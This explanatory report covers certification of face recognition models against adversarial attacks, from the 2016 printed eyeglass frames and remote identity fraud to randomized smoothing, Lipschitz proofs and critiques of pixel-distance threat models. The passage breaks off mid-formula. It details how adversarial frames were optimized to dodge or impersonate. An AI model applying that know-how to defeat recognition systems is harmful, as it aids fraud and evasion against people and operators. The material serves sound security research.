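# Certifying machine learning against unanticipated attacks: the case of facial recognition

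## How face recognition works and how it is attacked

Facial recognition software determines whose face a picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same person. Modern systems use machine learning, in which a model adjusts millions of internal numbers until it correctly sorts a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than following rules that people wrote. People can deliberately cause these models to make mistakes. Buyers and regulators would like some assurance in advance that a system will withstand attacks, and "certification" refers to two rather different ways of providing it. Both start from a description of the attacks they cover, but attackers can use others, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can promise about those.

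### The eyeglass frames of 2016

An early and much-cited attack used printed glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed a coloured pattern on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, cut out the shape of a thick-rimmed frame and fixed it to a real pair of glasses. Printing a frame cost about $0.22. Three of the four researchers wore the glasses in front of a camera. The frames covered about 6.5% of each picture after software had cropped and aligned it to 224 by 224 pixels.

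A wearer attempted either *dodging*, which means getting the system to identify her as anyone else, or *impersonation*, which means getting it to identify her as a specific other person.

To find the pattern, the researchers photographed the wearer 30 to 50 times without the glasses, drew a frame of plain colour onto the photographs, and calculated how the network's output would shift if each pixel of the frame changed slightly. They nudged the colours in the helpful direction and repeated this up to 300 times. At each step they also moved the frame by up to three pixels and rotated it by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would survive glasses shifting on a nose. The technique is gradient descent, which also trains the networks themselves. For impersonation, the quantity they drove down was

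Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over the photographs x. Here r is the change to the picture, f(x + r) is the network's list of probabilities for the people it knows, and t is the target; the loss is small when the target's probability is high. TV, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras capture abrupt jumps in colour badly. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours outside the printer's range. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ (0.15 and 0.25) set the weight of those two concerns. The calculation took a laptop of the time about 4.4 hours.

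When the team could alter any pixel of the face directly in the image file, the attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, too little for a person to notice. But printing and scanning a pattern introduces an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so such a faint change would be lost before it reached the network. Glasses avoid this problem by putting strong colours on a small object that people wear anyway.

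The physical tests used two networks, one that could recognize ten people and one that could recognize 143. Each percentage below is a share of the photographs from one session. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence in the target also reached a minimum level.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
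| 10 people | Author A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Author B | 97.22% | Author C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Author C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Author A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Author B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Author C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was much easier than impersonation, since any wrong answer will do. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was trying to pass for whom. Author C had unusual trouble with dodging, and none of his photographs with the ordinary frames fooled the ten-person network. The authors guess that this was because he was the only glasses-wearer in its training data. His dodging figures against that network come from larger frames, which covered 10% of the image and were easier to notice.

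The physical test involved three wearers in a windowless room, at a fixed distance and with neutral expressions, so it was not a field trial. The attackers also knew every parameter of the network. Sharif and colleagues separately attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not see, and succeeded in all four impersonations they attempted, with between 25 and 134 queries on average. But in that attack they altered image files and did not print anything.

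*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide faces from recognition software, treats the 2016 frames as the founding example of physical attacks on face recognition and lists successors that include patterned fabric masks and medical bandages. In 2019 the original team, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, reported more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. The 2016 success rates don't show how a current product would fare, but the experiment is still useful because it is simple enough to analyze in detail.

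### From camera to decision

A face detector finds the face in a camera's picture and draws a box around it. The software crops the picture to that box, shifts and rotates the face into a standard position, and resizes the result to the model's input size. The model then turns the face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The model is trained so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The system measures the distance between the new embedding and one or more stored ones. If the distance is below the *match threshold*, the system reports a match, and a gate opens or a name appears on an officer's screen.

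The steps before the embedding, such as detecting and cropping the face, can decide whether an attack works. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, altered 3,000 celebrity photographs with three published attacks. They tuned each attack to one face detector and then ran the recognition system with another. In the worst pairing for the attacker, the success rate fell from 100% to 22%, although the recognition model stayed the same. An attacker who knows the model perfectly can therefore still fail by guessing the wrong face detector, but a defender cannot rely on that because the attacker may guess correctly.

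The networks of 2016 instead output a probability for each person on a fixed list, so adding a new person required further training. With embeddings, adding someone only requires storing one more list of numbers, so a system can add travellers or customers by the million.

*Verification* checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing their face with one stored face, as a phone does before unlocking. *Identification* works out who a person is by comparing their face with a whole gallery of stored faces. Each comparison could produce an accidental match, so a match threshold that works well at a passport gate may regularly produce wrong names in a search of millions of faces.

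Setting the threshold means trading *false matches*, where the system accepts the wrong person, against *false non-matches*, where it rejects the right one. The 143-person network of Sharif and colleagues is an example, though its threshold applies to probabilities instead of distances, so a higher threshold is stricter. At a threshold of 0.90, the network accepted 92.01% of genuine pictures and 0.4% of impostors. Raising the threshold until no impostors were accepted reduced genuine acceptances to 41.42%. The system would then have turned away nearly six in ten legitimate users, and Sharif and colleagues reasonably called it unusable.

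Those rates describe impostors who make no effort, so they don't estimate the false-match rate under attack. On the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 eliminated false matches among such impostors. At that threshold, author A in his printed glasses still passed for Milla Jovovich in nearly half of his photographs.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers use a *threat model* to specify what they assume an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the eyeglass experiments, the attacker wants to dodge recognition or impersonate someone else, knows the network completely, and can change only her own appearance, and only after training has ended. The threat model determines the *attack set*, which is all the altered versions of an input that it allows. For one photograph of author A, the attack set is every picture that can be made by recolouring only the frames.

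Much of the mathematical work on defences defines the attack set by distance from the original image. If an image is treated as a list of pixel values, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the changes to those values, the ℓ2 norm of the change is the straight-line distance, √(r₁² + r₂² + …). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attack set might be every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 8 from the original, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Croft and colleagues used this limit for two of their three attacks.

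A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Changing every value by 2 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 2 and an ℓ2 distance of about 776, and hardly anyone would see the change. If the frames of the glasses instead change the 6.5% of values they cover by 100 each, the ℓ∞ distance is 100 and the ℓ2 distance is about 9,900. An attack set limited to small distances therefore excludes the glasses, even though people who see them find them unremarkable.

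The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) provides a near-official vocabulary for how much an attacker knows. It calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and *black-box* if she has little or none, beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attackers often build a substitute model and devise an attack on it, hoping it will also work on the real target. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Researchers insist on adaptive attacks in evaluations because they repeatedly published defences that survived weak tests and then failed against stronger ones. NIST cites work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that got past 13 such defences.

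In the broad sense, an *adversarial example* is any input designed to make a model err. In the narrow sense, which many papers use, it is an input that the model handled correctly until someone made a small change to it. The printed frames fit the broad sense. Whether they also fit the narrow one depends on what "small" means, and the definition is disputed. This report uses the broad sense from here on.

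### Two things called a certificate

A *mathematical certificate* is a proof, sometimes holding with a stated high probability, that no input in a given attack set changes a model's answer to a particular input. NIST describes two main ways to produce one. Formal verification applies logical methods to the network's calculations, and it requires a great deal more computation as networks grow. *Randomized smoothing* repeatedly adds random noise to the input and takes the most frequent answer, which allows a proof for changes up to some ℓ2 distance, called the *certified radius*. The radius varies from picture to picture, and for some pictures the method yields no certificate.

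If a picture has a certified radius of 100 in ℓ2, such a proof guarantees that no change smaller than that can alter the model's prediction, even if no one has thought of the attack yet. The proof does not cover the hypothetical glasses, which are at a distance of 9,900.

A *product certificate* states that a commercial product met a required standard when a laboratory tried to deceive it with a list of attacks. These are typically *presentation attacks*, in which the tester shows the camera a photograph, a screen or a mask, and the laboratory counts how many succeed. The test does not prove that the product resists all such attacks, since a thousand masks may fail and the next one succeed. But it covers the whole product, including the camera and the detector, while a mathematical certificate usually covers only the model.

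Laboratory tests and mathematical proofs are both called "certification", which can cause confusion. A buyer may mistake a laboratory's pass for a guarantee, and a reader of research papers may mistake a theorem about pixel distances for evidence that a face-recognition door lock resists masks.

### Where face recognition is in use, and who would attack it

Police forces mainly use identification. NIST, in material on its tests of search algorithms, contrasts investigation after an event with automated uses such as aircraft boarding and access control, where false matches must be rare and a human seldom has to step in. In an investigation, the software can return its closest candidates, however weak the resemblance, because an officer is expected to review them. The people with a motive to attack are those who don't want to be found, such as burglars and peaceful protesters, and they only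 need to dodge recognition. Someone could also impersonate another person to lay a false trail.

The officer is a weaker check than that arrangement implies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a misidentification by face recognition. No attacker was involved in these cases. In one, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Reviewers who miss a difference like that may also miss an odd pattern on a pair of glasses.

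At borders and airports, the traveller usually claims an identity and the system verifies it, while searches against watchlists run alongside. An impostor tries to pass verification with someone else's document, and a wanted person tries to avoid being matched at all. Staff nearby would notice a crude mask, so an attack here does need to be inconspicuous, as the 2016 frames were meant to be. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security is looking for a single matching platform to serve its border, immigration and transport security agencies as well as the Secret Service. A common platform would be easier to repair after an attack, but it would also give an attacker one matcher to study instead of several.

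Remote identity checks ask a person at home to photograph an identity document and then their own face, typically to open an account or claim a benefit. Attackers can make money by fooling these checks, so real attacks are well documented. Some involve only a wig or someone else's photograph and don't require gradient descent. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that checks identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, when pandemic unemployment benefits were on offer. People wore masks, showed images or videos of others, or used deepfakes. Federal prosecutors say that in a later case a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences through the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

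During a remote check, nobody is in the room to notice if an attacker looks strange. She can also bypass the camera with an *injection attack*, which feeds the system images that its camera didn't take. Biometric Update reports that the tools for detecting these attacks and the standard tests for those tools are both still maturing. Remote checks also validate an identity document, and in a recent Homeland Security trial of seven vendors' document validation, results ranged from qualified success to what Biometric Update called "abysmal failure".

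Phones verify one owner, usually many times a day. The likely attacker is a thief or someone who lives with the owner, and would gain access to the phone's contents and any payment or banking app that accepts the same face. Nobody else is watching the attempt. Researchers therefore often use phones to test attacks outside the laboratory. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which covers 40 papers, describes researchers who wore their printed artefacts and tried to unlock an iPhone 11, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro. Limits on the number of attempts are important. Sharif and colleagues remarked that even their weakest impersonations, which worked about one time in six when no minimum confidence applied, might be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts.

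## The case for mathematical guarantees

In 2013 two groups of researchers independently showed that tiny changes to an input could fool a trained classifier. Since then, researchers have repeatedly published defences that others have broken. The defence that has lasted best is *adversarial training*, in which developers search for these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, while they train a model and add them to its training data. But the search can miss some adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that testing such a model can show only that a specific attack found none. The measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, and a newly published attack may lower it.

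A mathematical certificate works from the other side. In symbols, it guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the picture, f(x) is the model's answer and ε is the certified radius. The way an attacker arrives at x′ does not appear in the statement. She may know every parameter of the model, have unlimited computing power, or use a method that someone will invent in ten years, and the answer still won't change.

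A new attack may use a better method of finding a harmful change, or it may make a kind of change that nobody had considered. Better methods broke most of the defences that have failed, and a valid certificate rules out any such attack within the attack set, the set of changes it covers. It gives no protection against changes outside that set, and critics object that the usual sets leave out the attacks that matter.

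### Why start with small pixel changes

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the usual choice of attack set, a ball of pictures within some distance of the original. (ℓp names the family of norms that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) They call resistance to such changes a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, but they don't claim that real attackers stay inside the ball. A change too faint to see carries no information about whose face is in the picture, so a model that changes its answer because of it must be relying on something other than the face.

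They also see these balls as a base for wider guarantees. Several methods that deal with other kinds of change borrow the same definitions and tools, and in some experiments, models trained to resist small pixel changes also resisted other changes better.

Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the ideal attack set, all the pictures that a person would say show the same thing, in a form that a proof could use. A developer could train a second model to judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker could then fool both models, and any certificate that relied on the second model would be unsound. A distance between pixel values is crude, but a computer can calculate it exactly and an attacker can't fool the calculation. This is a good reason to use distances in proofs, but a weaker reason for a buyer to care about the result, unless the certified radius is large enough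 to include changes that somebody would actually make.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing is the easiest certification method to apply to a large model because it uses only the model's outputs. The description below assumes pixel values from 0 to 1.

1. Add a separate random number to every pixel value of the picture, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
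2. Run the model on the noisy picture and record its answer.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and give the most frequent answer as the final one.

If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies also moves slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't shift very far. The proof calculates the largest possible shift.

Suppose the model names the right person on 90% of the noisy copies. The attacker adds a change δ. For a given size of δ, the damage depends on where in the cloud the other 10% of copies lie, and nobody knows that. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst arrangement puts all of them on the side towards which the attacker is pushing, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that arrangement, the right answer's share of the vote after the attack is

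Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here p_A is the share before the attack, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve's area to the left of the point z standard deviations above its centre. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.5 could cut the 90% share to 61% at worst. A change of size 0.64 could cut it to 50%, and with a larger change the right answer might lose.

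With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on p_B, the share of the runner-up, and the certified radius in ℓ2 is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64 again. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change there is some model with the same shares that the change would fool.

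Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them from samples and uses a cautious lower bound for p_A. Because of this sampling, the certificates hold with a stated high probability, not with certainty. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies give the winning answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ, which is 1.6 here.

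On the scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 is about 163. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single value by 163, or 100 values by 16 each. If she changed every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, she could change each by less than half a step. The barely visible change in the earlier example, 2 per value, is nearly five times the radius. Cohen and colleagues respond that high-resolution pictures stay recognizable under heavier noise, so σ, and the radius with it, can grow with resolution.

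However, heavier noise reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
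| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

At the time, no other certified method worked on ImageNet. The certified accuracies are modest, but no later attack within the radius can reduce accuracy below them, apart from a small statistical risk of error.

### Proof from the network's own arithmetic

A second approach uses the model's internals to calculate how far its output could change. The simplest version replaces each number in the model's calculation with an interval.

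A toy network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and two neurons. The first neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ + x₂, and each outputs zero if its sum is negative. The network's score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and a positive score means "match". Without an attack, the neurons output 1.4 and 0.8, so the score is 0.6.

If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the possible inputs form an ℓ∞ ball, with the first input in [0.5, 0.7] and the second in [0.1, 0.3]. The first neuron then lies in [1.1, 1.7] and the second in [0.6, 1.0], so the score is at least 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1. Because this bound is positive, four lines of arithmetic are enough to prove that the network outputs "match" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

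If the attacker can move each input by 0.2, the same calculation puts the score between −0.4 and 1.6, so the proof fails even though no attack exists. While both neurons are active, the score equals x₁, which never falls below 0.4. The interval method pairs the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, although no single input produces both. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid them, but exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

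*Lipschitz* certificates summarize the whole network in one number. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the gap between the best score and the runner-up is called the margin. For ℓ2 distances, no change smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer. The √2 is there because an attacker can push the top score down and the runner-up up at the same time.

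Any network built from standard layers, other than the attention layers used in transformers, has such a constant, but finding it exactly is impractical. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, which is often far too high. In the toy network, the first layer stretches distances by at most 2.62 and the final subtraction by at most 1.41, so L is at most 3.70. Only one score has to stay above zero, so the certified radius is 0.6 / 3.70, or about 0.16, but the nearest input that actually removes the match is 0.6 away.

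Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch distances, so that L is at most 1 for the whole network, and train them to produce large margins. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, compares one with a standard network on the same small photograph. The standard network had a margin of 10.2, which looks very confident, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

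Brau and colleagues also show that randomized smoothing relies on the same principle. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so the added noise gives a Lipschitz bound to a model built without one. The 0.64 above follows from this bound.

### Training, evaluation and use

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages at which a developer can certify a model. During training, the developer can include certification in the training objective, so that the model learns to be certifiable. During evaluation, the developer calculates certified accuracy on a test set. During use, the system tries to certify each picture as it arrives, and abstains if it can't.

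For evaluation, mathematical guarantees establish that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the radius. The proof assumes that a change within the radius never alters the true answer, and that inputs with different true answers are at least two radii apart. The limit applies to expected accuracy on pictures like those in the test set, so a test set of studio portraits would provide little evidence about accuracy on street-camera pictures.

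Certification during use suits a passport gate. Suppose someone has altered a picture by no more than ε before it reaches the model. The system doesn't have the original, but if it can certify the altered picture at radius ε, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have given both the same answer. The gate can act on certified answers and send everyone else to an officer. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may deliberately cause abstentions to make the system less useful, and at a busy airport that could mean long queues. Certification also doesn't ensure that an answer is correct. The model may confuse a traveller with somebody else without any attack, and as Brau and colleagues stress, if it is confidently wrong about a picture, its certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for nearby pictures.

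The time needed to certify one picture determines which methods can work at a gate. Mangal and colleagues report that, on a small network trained without certification in mind, leading proof methods could take five minutes per picture and finished on at most 80% of pictures. Smoothing needs between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the model per picture, according to Delattre and Cao's tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (2025). At 10 milliseconds per run, 10,000 consecutive runs would take 100 seconds. A Lipschitz network needs only one run, because the developer has already fixed L and the run that produces the answer also gives the margin.

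Smoothing has had the advantage of certifying larger radii, up to an ℓ2 radius of about 3, against about 0.5 for Lipschitz networks, according to Delattre and Cao. The gap may be closing. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. They also report the best results so far, with and without certification, on three datasets of smaller images.

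Researchers disagree about whether certified models must remain less accurate. Several well-known papers describe an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Mangal and colleagues reply that these results assume overlapping classes, in which two nearly identical inputs can have different correct answers. If the classes are separated, they argue, there is always some function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify by its Lipschitz constant. Training may not find this function, however, and they concede that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would need. The LipNeXt results are encouraging on that point because larger networks did help.

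Other evidence is less encouraging. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that, on a standard set of small images, doubling the training data raises certified accuracy by only about 5%. They also know of no transformer, the type of network behind most recent progress in AI, that anyone has certified at radii comparable with those of older designs. But adversarial training also needs a lot of data and computation. Its best result on the same images is 74% accuracy under attack, without any proof, after training on 300 million generated images. By one extrapolation, approaching its ceiling of roughly 90% would take about a billion times as much computation.

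Software that implements a correct theorem can still produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others used formal methods to check a published certification program and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. One general cause is a common shortcut for estimating L that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Developers can fix this by using a method that approaches from above, so the flaw doesn't undermine the idea of certification, but a buyer has to trust the program as well as the proof.

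### Carrying the proof over to faces

Most of this work concerns classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, but modern face recognition compares embeddings, often of people who were not in the training data. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first certificate for this setting.

Suppose a system compares embeddings by straight-line distance, with a match threshold of 1.1, and the embedding of a traveller's new picture lies 0.8 from her stored embedding. If the model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, changing the picture moves its embedding by no more than the size of the change. An attacker who wants to prevent the match must therefore change the picture by at least 0.3. The same reasoning, which doesn't depend on who the people are, also limits impersonation, where the attacker has to bring the distance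 below the threshold.

In practice, most systems compare the angle between two embeddings and ignore their length, which complicates the proof. Paik and colleagues show that a Lipschitz constant of 1 is still sufficient, and that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding before the system discards it. The reason is geometric. Moving the tip of a long arrow by a given distance turns it less than moving the tip of a short one. If an attacker needs to turn an embedding of length ρ through an angle γ (less than 90 degrees) to cross the threshold, she must move it by at least

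ρ · sin γ

and must change the picture by at least as much. If the gap to the threshold is 20 degrees, for example, an embedding of length 1 gives a radius of 0.34, and one of length 5 gives 1.71.

This makes the length of the embedding a security property. Paik and colleagues found that applying a training method to a typical face recognition system produced only a very small certified radius. A likely reason is that training on angles alone does nothing to lengthen the embeddings. They propose a different training method that produces larger radii, and support it with experiments on a proof-of-concept system. They also derive an upper limit on the radius any such model can achieve, however it is trained.

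The result shows that proof is possible for the kind of comparison face recognition uses, including for strangers. It covers small alterations to an existing picture. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that instead generates an adversarial face, and reports that the attack exposed a potential vulnerability even in the certified model of Paik and colleagues.

### Widening the attack set

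Supporters of certification can answer part of the objection about narrow attack sets by proving guarantees for other sets. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values a great deal, so a guarantee that covers only small pixel changes does not apply. But the angle alone fully describes the rotation, and Mangal and colleagues point to work that sets bounds on such parameters instead of on pixels. Smoothing can then add noise to the angle. If σ is 5 degrees and the vote shares are again 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives a certified range of about 6.4 degrees in either direction, ignoring small errors from redrawing the pixels.

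Patches need a different argument, based on counting votes, because an attacker may use any colours within a small area. Suppose a model predicts a person's identity from a vertical strip 20 pixels wide, at each of the 224 positions across a picture, wrapping round at the edge. The system then takes the most frequent of the 224 answers. A patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 49 of the strips. In the worst case, it moves 49 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 98. If the winner leads by more than 98 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its colours.

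This is much closer to the printed glasses of 2016 than a limit on pixel distance is. But the defender must choose the width in advance, and a frame that runs across the whole face would touch nearly every vertical strip. Horizontal bands would work better against such a frame, though a band 20 pixels high shows little of the face.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, went further and certified models against changes in recognizable facial attributes. They used StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Earlier researchers had found directions in the space of these numbers that roughly correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Pérez and colleagues judged by eye how far they could move a face in each direction before it looked like someone else, and treated every face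 within those limits as the same person.

The first experiment attacked three widely used face recognition models by searching within the limits, using 5,000 generated faces in a collection of 100,000. The best model, ArcFace, still recognized 84.9% of the attacked faces, and the other two recognized 76.9% and 71.0%. For all three, the attack was directed mostly at the eyeglasses attribute.

Pérez and colleagues then applied randomized smoothing, adding noise to the five attribute values instead of to the pixels. They certified 500 faces, using 100 samples to choose each answer and 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace and 0.58 and 0.53 for the other two models. These radii are in units of attribute change, so they can't be compared with the 0.64 in the pixel example. Few faces had a certificate that covered the whole region in which they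 considered the identity unchanged.

They conclude from the missing certificates that stronger attacks could fool the models, but this doesn't follow, because a proof can fail even when no attack exists. The toy network showed this, and smoothing has the same limitation. Their own search is better evidence of weakness, since it fooled ArcFace on about 15% of the faces.

The guarantee also depends on StyleGAN. Pérez and colleagues note that its pictures may contain flaws, that its training data is probably biased, and that the five directions are not cleanly separated, so changing one attribute may change another. A passport gate would also first have to estimate the numbers that would generate a real traveller's face, because the certificate starts from those numbers and the camera supplies only a photograph.

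## The case that these guarantees cover the wrong attacks

A certificate for small pixel changes helps the operator of a face recognition system if attackers make only small changes, or if a model that withstands small changes also withstands the larger ones attackers make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues doubted both in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped make small pixel changes the standard test a few years earlier. He had meant them as an easy-to-score toy problem and hoped solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions did well on the toy problem but didn't seem to carry over.

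Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules for the attacker in all of them. The attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the model then makes a mistake. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey such rules and didn't find one.

### Five kinds of freedom

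They propose starting from what an attacker can really do, which they call her *action space*. It depends on whether she chooses the starting picture and on what must remain true of the picture she submits.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given picture, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given picture, with any changes that keep its content | Getting an intimate picture of a particular person past a social network's filter |
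| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a human observer | Walking past guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attackers often prefer attacks that are hard to notice, because these may work for longer or be easier to deny. But if a faint change fails, they can try a more visible one or start from a different picture, and the rules in the defence papers forbid both.

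Most uses of face recognition fall near the bottom of the table. Phone thieves and people who attack remote identity checks are almost unconstrained, while an attacker at a staffed airport gate has to avoid suspicion. A person who alters her own passport photograph comes closest to the top row, because a clerk may compare the photograph with her face. Even then, the photograph only has to look like her. The clerk never saw the original, so it doesn't matter how much the pixels have changed.

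Gilmer and colleagues describe one face recognition case in more detail. A group of people are banned from an area, and cameras search for their faces, which are all in a database. Guards make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour, but they don't know what the banned people look like. The group succeeds if any one of them gets in. They can choose who goes, and that person can wear any disguise that leaves her face mostly uncovered and believable. She could use make-up or prosthetics to look like someone else entirely, so the distance between her disguised and undisguised faces doesn't affect security unless the guards have seen her before.

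They also doubt that the printed glasses of 2016 would get an attacker through a staffed checkpoint. An attacker who has to impersonate a specific person would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which might fool the guard as well as the software. This criticism is fair for impersonation but weaker for dodging, where the wearer doesn't need to resemble anyone and a $0.22 frame is much less trouble than a prosthetic.

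An attacker who can choose which picture to submit may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, she submits an ordinary picture and hopes the model gets it wrong. The banned group could do this by sending whichever member the system recognizes worst. Any defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, going from the lightest to the heaviest noise added 23 mistakes per hundred pictures.

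Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and said so in the paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them from one model to another. He therefore thinks developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how common attacks are. He cites a comparison in which one defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. That calculation counts all errors equally, but at a passport gate, admitting an impostor is worse than sending an honest traveller to an officer, so the defence could be worthwhile there with far fewer attackers.

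### Who moves first

Suppose the attacker has to choose a method of making masks or altered pictures first, without reference to the defender's model. Her method will produce a stream of similar inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. If the defender has to choose a model first, the attacker can study it and design each input around its weaknesses, so the defender has no fixed stream to learn from.

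Gilmer and colleagues think much confusion came from papers that didn't state which order they assumed. Researchers proposed detectors for adversarial examples, tested them against existing attacks and reported success. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then defeated many of these detectors with new attacks designed to evade them. The detectors might still have been useful to someone who could respond to each attack after seeing it.

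A mathematical certificate holds even in the worst case for the defender, where the attacker moves last and has full knowledge of the model. But the proof covers only a very small set of possible actions. People who attack deployed face recognition usually know little about the model and can show it almost anything.

Many real attackers and defenders also adapt to each other repeatedly. Spammers and the designers of spam filters have done so for decades, and no filter has ever had to be perfect. An operator who can update a face recognition system between attacks relies less on a proof than one who can't, although a thief with a stolen phone may need to fool the system only once.

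### The mismatch in numbers

A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face recognition models, holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose randomized smoothing has certified such a picture at an ℓ2 radius of 0.64, as in the earlier example.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, prove a theorem about attackers who work in a different norm from the certificate. If a certificate covers changes up to r_p in the ℓp norm, an attack may exist at any ℓq size above

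min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p

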